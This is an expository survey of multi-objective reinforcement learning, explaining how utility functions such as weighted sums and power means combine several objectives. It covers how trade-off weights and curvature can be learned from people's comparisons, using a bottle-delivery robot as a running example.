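# Learning Trade-off Weights and Utility Curvature from People for Agents with Several Objectives

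## Agents with several objectives and the function that combines them

Multi-objective reinforcement learning trains software agents to pursue several goals at once. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to maximise one number, the reward, but many tasks are hard to reduce to one number. The operator of a hydroelectric reservoir, for example, wants electricity, water for the farms downstream and a low risk of flooding, and past a certain point improving one of these worsens the others. An agent that controls the dam gates needs a function that combines its performance on all three goals into a single score. That function has to come from people, because it expresses how much of one goal they would give up for another. People rarely have a formula for it ready, so researchers try to infer it from comparison queries, which ask a person which of two or more outcomes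 they prefer.

Suppose a delivery robot carries bottles from a storeroom to a counter, and its owner wants them delivered quickly and unbroken. The robot's policy specifies the action it takes in each situation, or the probability of taking each action. Every policy earns a reward vector, which is a list of scores with one entry per objective. Here the first entry is speed and the second is care, which is high when few bottles break. In *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022) give their agents nearly the same task in a simulated corridor of five tiles. The agent can carry two bottles together to save a trip, but it then has a 10% chance of dropping one on a tile along the way. Every time step lowers the score for speed, and a bottle on the floor lowers the score for care.

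Some policies can be ruled out without knowing anyone's preferences. If one robot policy is faster and knocks over fewer bottles than another, no owner has reason to choose the slower one. Ruling out such policies leaves the Pareto front, the set of attainable reward vectors from which no policy can improve one objective without worsening another. Choosing among these vectors requires a utility function, also called a scalarisation or aggregation function, which turns a reward vector into one number expressing a person's preference. In *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) generally require only that utility increase when some score improves and none gets worse.

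The simplest utility function is the weighted sum, which multiplies each objective's score by a weight and adds the results. The weights are positive numbers that add up to one, and each sets how much its objective counts. Most work in the field still assumes this form, according to *Utility-Based Soft Masking for Continual Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Deschamps, Chaput and colleagues, 2026). The form is attractive because, once the weights are fixed, the weighted sum is an ordinary reward and every standard learning method applies.

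### How a weighted sum arrives at extremes

Suppose that rushing earns the robot 3 for speed and 0 for care, written (3, 0), while a careful policy earns (1, 1). With weights of one half each, the weighted sum is 1.5 for rushing and 1 for the careful policy, so the robot rushes and breaks the bottles. If utility is instead the lowest score, rushing gets 0 and the careful policy gets 1, so the robot chooses the careful policy. The two vectors come from *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024), where the entries are two people's welfare rather than one agent's scores on two objectives, but the arithmetic is the same.

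If care has more than two thirds of the weight, the careful policy, (1, 1), wins. But if the robot also has a third option, (0, 3), in which it creeps along, breaks nothing and delivers almost nothing, no weights will select (1, 1). That policy always scores 1, while the policy that specialises in the more heavily weighted objective scores at least 1.5. Changing the weights therefore only switches the robot from one extreme to the other.

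This depends on the shape of the front. If the careful policy had earned (2, 2), a weighted sum would have selected it under any weights between one third and two thirds, including equal weights. A weighted sum misses compromises where the front bends inward but can find them where it bulges outward, so it doesn't always push agents to an extreme. It does keep the exchange rate constant on every front. The exchange rate is how much of one objective a person would give up, at a given point, for one more unit of another. Under a weighted sum, an owner with one intact bottle left would trade it for the same few seconds that an owner with fifty would accept for one bottle.

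### The case for curvature, and how it can overshoot

With a concave utility function, the exchange rate between objectives changes with how much of each the agent has already achieved. Returns diminish as an objective improves, so a robot that is already fast gets little credit for going faster and a lot for breaking fewer things. Curvature is how far the function bends away from a weighted sum.

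Smith and colleagues give several reasons for making agents loss averse. One is that people are loss averse themselves, and try harder to avoid a loss than to secure a gain of the same size. Another is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the utility function prevents any one objective from dominating, the agent won't optimize any single measure very hard, and a flaw in one of them should do less damage. This is plausible, but they don't test it.

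They also decline to use the minimum itself, which they think would be too inflexible for an agent with dozens of objectives. For example, the minimum ranks a robot that scores (1.1, 1.1) on speed and care above one that scores (9, 1), giving up nearly eight points of speed for a tenth of a point of care. That trade is as lopsided as the behaviour the minimum was supposed to prevent.

An extreme trade-off is therefore a choice that gives up nearly all of one objective for gains in another, or one that gives up large gains in one objective for a tiny gain in another. Too little curvature makes the first kind more likely, and too much makes the second more likely. What counts as "nearly all" or "tiny" is a matter of judgement, and some owners would endorse such a choice. Somebody shipping a rare vaccine, for example, may want that tenth of a point. But an agent should have good evidence of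 such a preference before acting on it.

### Power means

To learn curvature from people, it helps to have a family of utility functions in which a single number controls it. The usual choice is the weighted power mean. For positive scores $r_1, \dots, r_n$ and weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$ that add up to one, it is

$$M_p(r; w) = \left( \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \, r_i^{\,p} \right)^{1/p} \quad \text{for } p \neq 0, \qquad M_0(r; w) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} r_i^{\,w_i}.$$

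At p = 1 this is the weighted sum. At p = 0 it is the weighted product, which with equal weights is the geometric mean, and as p goes to minus infinity it becomes the minimum. A lower p means more curvature. Take a rushing robot that earns (9, 1) and a steady one that earns (4, 4), with equal weights:

| p | Utility function | Rushing (9, 1) | Steady (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | weighted sum | 5 | 4 |
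| 1/2 | between sum and product | 4 | 4 |
| 0 | weighted product | 3 | 4 |
| −1 | harmonic mean | 1.8 | 4 |
| −∞ | minimum | 1 | 4 |

The steady robot's utility stays at 4 whatever the curvature, because the mean of two equal scores is always that score. The rushing robot's utility falls as p falls, and the preference switches at p = 1/2. With the same weights and available policies, an agent with p = 0.6 rushes and an agent with p = 0.4 does not.

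Two features of the family matter for learning it. At minus infinity the weights disappear from the formula, as Pardeshi and colleagues point out, so an owner who adopts the minimum cannot make care count for more than speed except by rescaling the scores. The formula also works only with positive scores, but penalties are often negative. Smith and colleagues avoid this problem by applying a different concave function to each score x before adding up. The function is ln(x + 1) for positive scores and 1 − e^(−x) for the rest, so it flattens slowly above zero and drops ever more steeply below.

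Pardeshi and colleagues cite a result that power means are the only family of functions to satisfy a set of reasonable axioms for social welfare, such as monotonicity and invariance to scale. This is a good argument for using them when a policy maker weighs the interests of citizens. It is weaker for a robot that trades off speed and care, because these objectives, unlike citizens, have no claim to fair treatment, and an owner's preferences between them could curve in a way that no single p captures. For one agent's objectives, the power mean is better seen as a convenient assumption.

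Curvature already affects the training of language models. In *C-MORAL*, Gao, Jeon and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to redesign drug molecules. Its success rate fell from 33.7% to 24.2% when the reward was the arithmetic mean of the property scores, but rose to 39.7% when it was the geometric mean. However, they counted a redesign as successful only if all the required properties were right at once.

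### The average run and the single run

Anyone using a curved utility function must decide whether to apply it to the average result or to each result separately, a choice that doesn't matter for weighted sums. Deschamps and colleagues give the example of a car whose owner wants at least a minimum of both speed and comfort. If the car drives fast for the first half of the year and comfortably for the second, its yearly averages are excellent for both, but the owner doesn't get an acceptable ride on any day.

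Under the scalarised expected return (SER) criterion, the agent maximises the utility of its average return, $u(\mathbb{E}[R])$, where $R$ is the total reward vector from a run. Under the expected scalarised return (ESR) criterion, it maximises the average utility of its returns, $\mathbb{E}[u(R)]$. Suppose the car earns (9, 1) on fast days and (1, 9) on comfortable days, with equal numbers of each, and the utility function is the product with equal weights, $u(R) = \sqrt{R_1 R_2}$. The average return is (5, 5), so the car's utility is 5 under SER. Each day has a utility of 3, so its utility is 3 under ESR. A steadier car that earns (4, 4) every day has a utility of 4 under both criteria, so it is worse than the alternating car under SER but better under ESR. The two criteria always agree when the utility function is a weighted sum.

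In *AETDICE*, Kim, Suh and colleagues (2026) work out a two-step decision problem whose numbers fit these three returns. The best policy under SER picks at random between the two lopsided actions, and the best under ESR always takes the balanced action. An agent with a weighted sum takes whichever lopsided action favours its more heavily weighted objective. Under ESR, the best action also depends on what the agent has already collected. If it already has two points on the first objective, the balanced action leads to (6, 4) and the action that favours the second objective leads to (3, 9). The products are 24 and 27, so the lopsided action is now better. Standard learning methods evaluate future reward without regard to past reward, so a curved utility function does not simply turn the task back into an ordinary one with a single reward.

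The right criterion depends on how the person experiences the results. Hayes and colleagues compare two commuters. SER suits the one with a relaxed employer, who can make up for a late day with an early one. The other pays a fine for every late arrival and needs ESR. Similarly, SER suits a warehouse that moves thousands of bottles a week, while a family moving its china once needs ESR.

### Three times at which preferences can enter

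Hayes and colleagues sort multi-objective problems partly by when the user's preferences become available. In the simplest case, the owner supplies the weights and the curvature before learning starts, and the robot learns the single policy that suits them. In practice, an engineer often guesses at a reward, watches the resulting behaviour, and adjusts the numbers until the behaviour looks acceptable. Hayes and colleagues object that this search is partly blind and can stop far short of the best policy, and that engineers end up making trade-offs that the people affected should make.

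The owner can also express preferences after learning. The system first computes a set of policies that contains a best one for every utility function the owner might have, and the owner then picks from the set. The owner does not have to state a formula and chooses among policies the robot can actually carry out. However, this approach requires more computation, especially when the curvature of the utility function is uncertain. A comparatively small set is enough if the function is known to be a weighted sum, but the set may have to cover the whole Pareto front if the function may be curved and the robot must not randomise between policies.

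The third possibility is to ask the user during learning. The agent learns about its environment and its user at the same time, asking questions as candidate policies take shape. Hayes and colleagues describe a traveller who can easily state limits on cost and time and struggles to put numbers on comfort and reliability, but can still rank a few proposed journeys. Early answers can then steer the search away from policies the traveller would never choose.

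### What has to be learned, and what an error might cost

All three arrangements depend on people in the same way, which raises the questions of whether people can supply the weights and the curvature and how the wrong curvature would affect the agent's choices.

People's answers may not be enough to determine the weights and curvature, because they may be inconsistent, and even consistent answers may fit several combinations. Small errors in the estimated curvature may also matter. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025), which applies power means to reinforcement learning under both SER and ESR, warns that small changes in the exponent p can sometimes lead to dramatically different policies.

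There is also a theoretical reason for concern. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that cares about every objective its designers care about and errs only in how it trades them off. They prove that if any point on the Pareto front is bad by human standards, some utility function of this kind will steer a sufficiently powerful optimiser to a point at least as bad. In their example, a restaurant agent values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but sacrifices satisfaction completely to serve more meals. The theorem shows only that such a function exists, not that training is likely to produce it, and it allows any continuous function that increases with every score. A power mean with a somewhat mistaken p is a much narrower kind of error, and the theorem doesn't establish whether it is enough to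 bring back the extreme trade-offs that curvature was meant to prevent.

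## What curvature means and what comparisons can reveal about it

Suppose an owner prefers the steady robot, which earns (4, 4) for speed and care, to the rushing robot, which earns (9, 1). Under a power mean with equal weights, this choice implies a p below 1/2. But the owner could have any of three reasons for it. The ninth point of speed may be worth much less than the second. Speed may be worth little to the owner while bottles are breaking. Or, if the scores vary from run to run, the owner may dislike the gamble. Each reason implies a different kind of curvature in the utility function, and an agent that confuses them can make wrong choices in situations the owner never judged.

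### Diminishing value, imbalance and risk

Decision analysts call the study of such preferences multiattribute utility theory. In *Tradeoffs under Certainty*, a chapter of their 1976 textbook, Keeney and Raiffa (2014) cover the case in which every option's outcome is certain.

Diminishing value within a single objective can look like risk aversion. Dyer and Sarin (1981), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, describe a person who is indifferent between three oranges for sure and a coin toss for eight oranges or none. The toss yields four oranges on average, so by the usual definition this person is risk averse. But if going from no oranges to three is as big an improvement for them as going from three to eight, then three oranges have half the value of eight, which is also the average value of the toss. In that case, diminishing value fully explains their indifference, and their attitude to risk plays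 no part.

This suggests a test. The analyst first asks the person which level of an objective is halfway in value between two others, and then which sure amount is as good as a coin toss between those two. If the sure amount is lower than the halfway point, the person dislikes risk itself. Dyer and Sarin write the utility function as $u(x) = u_v(v(x))$, where $v$ measures how much the person values each outcome and $u_v$ adds further curvature if the person dislikes risk. *Empirical and theoretical relationships between value and utility functions* demonstrates behavioural differences between functions built from gambles and functions built from judgements of value, so the distinction matters in practice. Reinforcement learning researchers tend to skip it. For example, *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithms for Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Hayes, Reymond and colleagues,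 2022) treats the square root as the utility function of a risk-averse user, although the person with the oranges could have a very similar function.

Dislike of imbalance concerns how the objectives interact. Here the analyst can ask whether raising speed from 1 to 4 is a bigger improvement when care is high than when care is low. If it makes no difference, the values of the two objectives simply add up, and any curvature comes from diminishing value within each. A common form for two objectives, which Haskell, Huang and Xu (2018), in *Preference elicitation and robust optimization with multi-attribute quasi-concave choice functions*, give for any number, keeps the two effects apart:

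$$u(r_1, r_2) = k_1 u_1(r_1) + k_2 u_2(r_2) + K k_1 k_2\, u_1(r_1)\, u_2(r_2).$$

The shapes of $u_1$ and $u_2$ express diminishing value. The constant $K$ is positive if a gain in speed is worth more when care is high. A power mean uses the single parameter $p$ to represent both diminishing value and this interaction between speed and care.

Questions about the size of an improvement are controversial because no choice a person makes can confirm the answer. The economist Mark Machina said he would respond to such a question by asking what it meant. *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions* (Smith and Dyer, 2021) reports his remark and shows how easily an analyst can misuse the answers. In its example, a patient values a life at its quality times the square root of its length, with consumption held constant. The longest life is 50 years, and quality runs from 0.2 to 1. If the analyst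 asks for the quality halfway up this range, the patient will naturally say 0.6.

But an analyst who is building a sum of separate terms needs a different halfway point, the quality at which the patient would give up as many years to rise from 0.2 to that point as to rise from that point to 1. That point is 0.447, and each step is worth 40 of the 50 years. An analyst who uses 0.6 concludes that quality has no curvature, and the resulting sum can rank lives in the wrong order.

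### Certain outcomes and lotteries

Choices between outcomes that are certain avoid this problem because they are real choices, but they reveal only how a person ranks the outcomes. The product $r_1 r_2$, its square root and its logarithm, $\ln r_1 + \ln r_2$, all rank every pair of outcomes identically. The objectives interact in the product but not in the sum of logarithms, where each has diminishing value instead. No number of these choices can distinguish the three functions, so the choices measure diminishing value and dislike of imbalance together.

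These comparisons can still determine p and the weights, because power means with different p rank some outcomes differently. Smith and Dyer give the general result that, with three or more objectives, an additive function exists if and only if the trade-offs within any group of objectives don't depend on the levels of the others. The function is then unique except for its zero and its unit. Power means satisfy this condition because $M_p$ ranks outcomes in the same order as a sum of separate terms in $r_i^{\,p}$ (or $\ln r_i$ when p = 0).

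An agent that follows SER, the criterion that applies utility to the average return, needs only the order in which people rank outcomes, provided that they judge the outcomes as averages. Any increasing transformation of the utility function then leaves the agent's best policy unchanged. Under ESR, which averages the utility of single runs, the transformation can change the best policy. For example, one robot might earn (9, 9) or (1, 1) with equal probability, while another always earns (4, 4). If utility is the geometric mean, the variable robot has the higher average utility, 5 against 4. If utility is the logarithm of the geometric mean, the constant robot does, with 1.39 against 1.10. Both functions fit an owner's choices between certain outcomes equally well.

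*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion for agents with a single reward. Error-free comparisons of behaviours reveal only their order, which is not enough to find the best policy in an environment with chance events. Choices between lotteries over behaviours are enough, because they determine each behaviour's utility up to the choice of zero and unit.

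The example also shows a limitation of power means. Multiplying both scores by some factor multiplies the power mean by the same factor, whatever p is. Under ESR, every power mean therefore values the toss between (9, 9) and (1, 1) at 5, the same as a guaranteed (5, 5). No choice of p can represent an owner who would take (4, 4) over the toss, which requires applying a concave function to the power mean.

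Some lotteries do reveal curvature in the trade-off between objectives. In *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making*, Röpke, Hayes and colleagues (2023) describe a patient who wants a treatment that is both effective and comfortable. One treatment gives (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability, and the other always gives (0.45, 0.45). The first has the better average, (0.5, 0.5), but if utility is the product of the two values, its expected utility is 0 and the second's is 0.2025. Risk aversion alone could not explain a preference for the second treatment if the patient valued outcomes by an equally weighted sum, because the first treatment always gives a total of 1 and the second always gives 0.9.

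A choice between two lotteries is harder to interpret. Suppose one gives (1, 1) or (0, 0) and the other gives (1, 0) or (0, 1), each with equal probability. Dyer and Sarin discuss this choice for a group of two people. Earlier writers had attributed a preference for the first lottery entirely to concern for equality. Dyer and Sarin object that a group that only adds up its members' welfare could also prefer it because it likes risk, since its total would be 2 or 0 instead of a certain 1. A person who is multivariate risk-averse, in Röpke and colleagues' sense, has the opposite preference and avoids the lottery that contains the worst outcome. This requires that a gain in one objective never be worth more when the other is higher, $\partial^2 u / \partial r_1 \partial r_2 \le 0$. For a power mean with p below 1 this derivative is positive, so under ESR the agent would rather have everything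 go well or badly together, which some owners who dislike imbalance will find reckless.

When people find lotteries hard to judge, Dyer and Sarin suggest measuring their attitude to risk on one objective and applying it to the others. A car buyer might answer questions about gambles on cost but not about gambles on appearance. This works if, as they conjecture, the attitude to risk is the same for every objective after removing the effect of diminishing value.

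### The exchange rate under a power mean

The exchange rate shows which certain outcomes carry information about p. Differentiating the power mean with respect to one score gives

$$\frac{\partial M_p}{\partial r_i} = w_i \, r_i^{\,p-1} M_p^{\,1-p}.$$

Dividing the derivative for the first objective by the derivative for the second cancels the last factor. What remains is the exchange rate, in units of the second objective per unit of the first:

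$$E = \frac{w_1}{w_2} \left( \frac{r_1}{r_2} \right)^{p-1}.$$

The formula also holds at p = 0. When the two scores are equal, the second factor is 1, so p has no effect. At (4, 4) with equal weights, an owner would give up one point of care for one point of speed whether p is 1 or −10. At (9, 1), the owner would give up one point of care for a point of speed if p = 1, a third of a point if p = 1/2, a ninth if p = 0, and an eighty-first if p = −1.

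Small trades around a balanced outcome therefore reveal the weights but almost nothing about curvature. With equal weights, (4.4, 3.6) has a power mean of 4 at p = 1, 3.98 at p = 0 and 3.96 at p = −1. Curvature makes (4, 4) slightly better, but people are unlikely to answer precisely enough for anyone to measure the difference.

Taking logarithms turns the formula into a straight line:

$$\ln E = \ln \frac{w_1}{w_2} + (p-1) \ln \frac{r_1}{r_2}.$$

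When the log of the exchange rate is plotted against the log of the ratio of the scores, the weights determine the line's height and p determines its slope. An analyst therefore needs exchange rates at two or more ratios, preferably far apart. If the weights are known and the owner misstates an exchange rate by a factor of two, the estimate of p is off by ln 2 / ln 9, or about 0.3, at scores of (9, 1). At (6, 4), it is off by 1.7, which is more than the difference in p between a weighted sum and a weighted product.

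### The mirrored question

Most comparison queries require only a choice, not an exchange rate. With equal weights, the rushing and steady robots tie at p = 1/2, so an owner who chooses (4, 4) must have a lower p.

But the weights may not be equal. Under a weighted sum with weight $w_1$ on speed, the rushing robot scores $9w_1 + (1 - w_1) = 1 + 8w_1$, which is less than 4 whenever $w_1$ is below 3/8. The owner's utility may therefore have no curvature, and the owner may simply care more about bottles than speed.

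To tell the two explanations apart, the analyst swaps the lopsided robot's scores and asks the owner to choose between (1, 9), a slow and careful robot, and (4, 4). Under a weighted sum, the slow and careful robot scores $9 - 8w_1$, which is less than 4 only if $w_1$ is above 5/8. No weight is both below 3/8 and above 5/8, so an owner who chooses (4, 4) both times does not have a linear utility function.

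Geometrically, the midpoint between (9, 1) and (1, 9) is (5, 5), which beats (4, 4) on both objectives. A weighted sum gives the midpoint the average of the scores for (9, 1) and (1, 9), so at least one of those two options must score higher than (4, 4). For the same reason, a weighted sum misses compromises wherever the Pareto front bends inward.

The pair of answers also limits p. An owner with a power mean prefers (4, 4) to (9, 1) exactly when

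$$w_1 < f(p) = \frac{4^p - 1}{9^p - 1},$$

and by symmetry prefers (4, 4) to (1, 9) exactly when $w_2 < f(p)$. Because the weights add up to one, both can hold only if $f(p)$ is greater than 1/2. The function $f$ falls as p rises and equals 1/2 at p = 1/2. The four possible pairs of answers therefore have these implications, leaving ties aside:

| (9, 1) or (4, 4) | (1, 9) or (4, 4) | What follows for a power mean |
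|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | (4, 4) | p is below 1/2, whatever the weights |
| (9, 1) | (1, 9) | p is above 1/2, whatever the weights |
| (4, 4) | (1, 9) | care has more weight than speed; p could be anything |
| (9, 1) | (4, 4) | speed has more weight than care; p could be anything |

An owner who chooses (4, 4) twice may still have quite unequal weights. The weight on speed can lie between 0.37 and 0.63 if p = 0, and between 0.16 and 0.84 if p = −1. The analyst can narrow p down by lowering the balanced option. Choosing (3, 3) over both lopsided robots implies that p is negative, and choosing (1.8, 1.8) over both implies that p is below −1.

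### Units, ranges and the zero point

The proof that the owner is not linear still holds after any change of units or shift of the zero point, but the values of the weights and of p can change. If an engineer multiplies every speed score by 4, the old tie becomes one between (36, 1) and (16, 4). At p = 1/2, the weights that preserve it are 1/3 for speed and 2/3 for care, although the owner's preferences have not changed. In general, multiplying a score by $c$ requires multiplying its weight by $c^{-p}$ and then rescaling the weights to add up to one. At p = 0 the weights stay the same, and at negative p the weight on speed goes up. A weight of 0.6 for care is therefore uninformative without the units and the value of p.

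Balance depends on units too. The steady robot's (16, 4) is no longer balanced after the units change, so the exchange rate there depends on both the weights and p. An analyst needs a spread of ratios in any units.

Many analysts avoid arbitrary units by scaling each objective from 0 at its worst level to 1 at its best, as Smith and Dyer do. An objective's weight then expresses the value of moving it from worst to best, so the weight depends on the range. Suppose an owner with a linear utility function values a point of speed and a point of care equally. If both scores run from 0 to 10, each weight is 1/2. If the available robots' care scores run only from 4 to 6, the weight on care drops to 1/6.

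Wakker (2008), in *Explaining the Characteristics of the Power (CRRA) Utility Family*, shows that the exponent of a power function, which determines its curvature, depends heavily on the zero point but not on the unit. For example, a person who would accept 299 for sure in place of a coin toss between 200 and 400 has an exponent of 0.94. If the same person adds 100,000 of existing wealth to every outcome and still gives up 1 to avoid the toss, the exponent is −19. Meyer and Meyer (2005), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, similarly show that economists' estimates of curvature depend on how each study defines and measures the outcome.

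The same problem arises with the robot's owner. If the engineer adds 10 to every score, the owner who was indifferent between (9, 1) and (4, 4) is now indifferent between (19, 11) and (14, 14). With equal weights, the p that fits this answer falls from 0.5 to about −0.87, so a learned p is safe to reuse only if the zero point stays the same. Scaling each objective so that its worst level is 0 also moves the zero point, so adding one very bad robot to the list could change the p that fits the owner's answers.

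Low exponents also give strange results when zero is close to the available outcomes. In Wakker's example, a person with an exponent of −1 prefers 2 dollars for sure to an even chance of 1 dollar or any prize, however large. Likewise, a power mean with p = −1 and equal weights ranks (2, 2) above (1, 1,000,000). If the engineer had set zero ten points lower, the same p would rank the second option higher.

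### Noise that looks like curvature

People don't always give the same answer to the same question. Under a logistic choice model, they are more likely to choose the better option when the difference in utility is larger. Skalse and colleagues point out that these noisy comparisons can reveal more than error-free ones, because the frequency of a choice shows how much better one option is. This requires unlimited data, and people's errors must follow the assumed pattern.

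Pardeshi and colleagues apply the logistic model to the logarithm of the power mean. The probability of choosing outcome $a$ over outcome $b$ is

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\tau \left[\ln M_p(a) - \ln M_p(b)\right]\right)},$$

where a higher $\tau$ means more consistent answers. Suppose an owner with equal weights chooses (4, 4) over (9, 1) in 73% of trials. This fits a fairly consistent owner with p = 0 and $\tau$ = 3.5. It also fits a less consistent owner with much more curvature, p = −1 and $\tau$ = 1.25. A different question can separate them, because the first owner would choose (3, 3) over (9, 1) half the time and the second would do so 65% of the time. But it takes about forty answers before that gap is twice the standard error.

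The confusion can be worse with other utility scales. If a model raises scores to the power p and then takes their difference, the units of that difference depend on p, and so do the units of $\tau$. *Psychological parameters have units* attributes the strong correlation between estimates of risk aversion and of consistency to this dependence, and shows that it makes comparing consistency between people with different risk aversion meaningless. A model based on the logarithm of the power mean avoids this problem, because multiplying all scores by a constant leaves the probabilities unchanged, but the ambiguity in the example above remains.

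A poorly chosen utility scale can reverse the relationship between curvature and choice. Apesteguia and Ballester show that in standard models of risky choice, the probability of choosing the safer option does not always rise with risk aversion, which can bias estimates of risk aversion. The same problem arises with the robots if utility is the weighted sum of $r_i^{\,p}/p$, with logarithms at p = 0. With $\tau$ = 3.5 and equal weights, the model predicts that an owner chooses (4, 4) over (9, 1) 73% of the time at p = 0 and 74% at p = −1, but only 59% at p = −5. An owner with p = −5 strongly dislikes imbalance, yet the model predicts almost indifferent choices because the low exponent shrinks the difference in utility between the options. If utility is instead the logarithm of the power mean, the probability of choosing a balanced option over a lopsided one keeps rising as p falls.

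Even then, low values of p are hard to tell apart. In simulations by Pardeshi and colleagues, estimates of p from comparisons were less consistent when the true value was −1.62 than when it was 1.62. They suggest that changes in p affect the fit less when p is negative. For example, the rushing robot's power mean falls from 5 to 3 as p goes from 1 to 0, but only from 1.41 to 1.15 as p goes from −2 to −5.

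## Learning linear weights while the agent learns to act

Most systems that question people while an agent is learning represent the utility function as a weighted sum and learn only its weights. With two objectives, this leaves one unknown number.

The agent proposes two behaviours, and the person chooses between them. The system uses the choice to update its estimate of the weights, and the agent trains on the weighted sum with the new estimate. Training then produces new behaviours for the person to compare.

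### How one answer cuts the set of weights

Suppose the delivery robot is able to learn five policies. Each has the highest weighted sum for some range of weights on speed:

| Policy | Speed | Care | Best if the weight on speed is |
|---|---|---|---|
| crawling | 0 | 10 | below 0.2 |
| slow | 4 | 9 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| steady | 7 | 7 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| brisk | 9 | 4 | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| racing | 10 | 0 | above 0.8 |

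At first the weight on speed, $w$, could be anything from 0 to 1. The robot learns the brisk and slow policies, and the owner prefers the slow one. The slow policy's weighted sum, $4w + 9(1-w)$, is higher than the brisk policy's, $9w + 4(1-w)$, only if $w$ is below 0.5, so the owner's answer rules out half of the possible weights.

The robot now trains with weights from the remaining half. At 0.1 it learns to crawl, and at 0.45 it learns the steady policy. The owner prefers the steady policy to crawling, so $w$ is above 0.3. The owner then prefers the slow policy to the steady one, so $w$ is below 0.4. The robot can stop asking, because the slow policy is best for any weight between 0.3 and 0.4.

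An owner who prefers reward vector $a$ to reward vector $b$ has weights that satisfy $w \cdot (a - b) > 0$. With two objectives, the possible weights form a line segment, and each answer rules out the weights on one side of a point. With three, they form a triangle, and each answer rules out the weights on one side of a straight line. If one policy in a question is better on every objective, the answer rules out no weights, because an owner with any of the possible weights would prefer that policy.

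If the owner clicks the wrong button on the first question, cutting removes the true weight permanently. Many methods therefore use the logistic choice model, which makes some weights less likely without ruling them out. Suppose weights of 0.35 and 0.65 are equally likely at first. At 0.35 the slow policy's weighted sum is 1.5 higher than the brisk policy's, and at 0.65 it is 1.5 lower. If the consistency parameter τ is 1, the owner chooses the slow policy with probability 0.82 if the true weight is 0.35 and 0.18 if it is 0.65. After that choice, the weight 0.35 has a probability of 0.82, which later answers can still lower.

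### From a target to a distribution over weights

Q-steering, an early interactive method that Vamplew and colleagues published in 2017, does not use weights. The user marks a target on a plot of the Pareto front, and the agent chooses actions that move its average reward vector towards that target, if necessary by alternating between lopsided policies. The user can move the target while the agent is learning. As with the alternating car, the result suits users who judge averages. They also have to be able to read the plot, which gets harder with every added objective.

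Interactive Thompson Sampling, which Roijers, Zintgraf and Nowé proposed in the same year, learns weights from comparisons. They studied a multi-armed bandit, where the agent repeatedly picks one of several options with random rewards. The average reward vector of each option and the user's weights are unknown, so the agent keeps a probability distribution over both. Bayesian logistic regression updates the distribution over weights after each answer, much as in the example above.

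To act, the agent draws one guess from each distribution and picks the option that would be best if both guesses were true. With the probabilities from the example, it would draw a weight of 0.35 in 82% of rounds and use the slow policy, and draw 0.65 in the other 18% and try the brisk one. As the agent gets more answers, it draws the wrong weight less often and so experiments less. In tests with simulated users, the method did almost as well as ordinary Thompson sampling that had the true utility function from the start.

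### Learning from old records

Experimenting in the real world can be slow and expensive. A company may have to run a new policy on its website's live traffic for two weeks to test it. *IMO3* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by estimating the reward vectors of new policies from records of an old one. If the new policy would take a recorded action twice as often as the old policy did, that record counts double in the estimate.

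Their method draws several hundred random weight vectors and computes the best policy for each. It then shows the system's designer the estimated scores of one policy at a time and asks whether they are acceptable. The probability of a yes is a logistic function of the weighted sum of the policy's scores. After $T$ answers, the method finds the weights that best fit the answers and returns the best policy under those weights.

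Before asking the first question, the method decides how often to ask about each policy so that the estimated weights are as precise as possible. Wang and colleagues also tried versions that adapted the questions to earlier answers, but none did better, at least when simulated designers gave the answers.

They prove that, with high probability, the loss in utility is at most

$$L \exp\left(-\frac{\Delta^2 c^2\, T}{2g}\right) + 2\lVert\theta\rVert \sqrt{\frac{d M^2 \log(2d/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

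In the first term, $L$ is the number of candidate policies and $\Delta$ is the utility gap between the best and the second best. The constant $c$ depends on how sharply the designer's answers respond to utility, and $g$ depends on the choice of questions. This term shrinks exponentially with the number of answers $T$. In the second term, $N$ is the number of records, $d$ the number of objectives, $\theta$ the true weight vector, $M$ a cap on how much a single record can count, and $\delta$ a small probability that the bound fails. The second term doesn't contain $T$, so a designer cannot make up for poor estimates of the scores by answering more questions.

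The experiments fit this pattern. Wang and colleagues tested the method on a standard benchmark and on problems in car safety, stock investment and news recommendation. It matched or beat the alternatives, but the gap between it and a version that used the true scores stayed roughly constant as the number of answers grew. The simulated designers had random linear weights and answered exactly as the logistic model assumes, so the experiments didn't test how the method performs when that model is wrong.

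### A limit on the number of questions

Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2023) return to comparisons in *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback* and ask how many are needed. In their model, the agent already knows how its environment works and has to learn only the user's preferences. The user compares two policies and answers "indistinguishable" if their utilities differ by no more than a small amount ε.

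The agent can know that one policy is better than another without knowing how much better. To measure the difference, Shao and colleagues use a policy that does nothing and earns zero on every objective. Suppose the owner's weight on speed is 0.35. The racing policy, (10, 0), is then worth 3.5, and the crawling policy, (0, 10), is worth 6.5. The agent asks the owner to choose between the two and learns that the owner prefers crawling. It then asks the owner to choose between racing and a mixture that crawls with probability α and otherwise does nothing. The mixture is worth 6.5α, so the owner is indifferent when α is 3.5/6.5, or about 0.54.

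A binary search finds this point quickly. The owner prefers racing at α = 0.5 and the mixture at 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5625. At 0.53125 the options differ by less than 0.05, so an owner with ε = 0.05 calls them indistinguishable. The ratio of the two weights is therefore about 0.531, which gives a weight on speed of 0.347.

With $k$ objectives, the agent first finds the best policy for each objective and asks the user which of these policies is best overall. It then adds policies whose reward vectors point in sufficiently different directions, which it can choose without further answers from the user. A binary search for each added policy gives a set of linear equations, which the agent solves for the weights.

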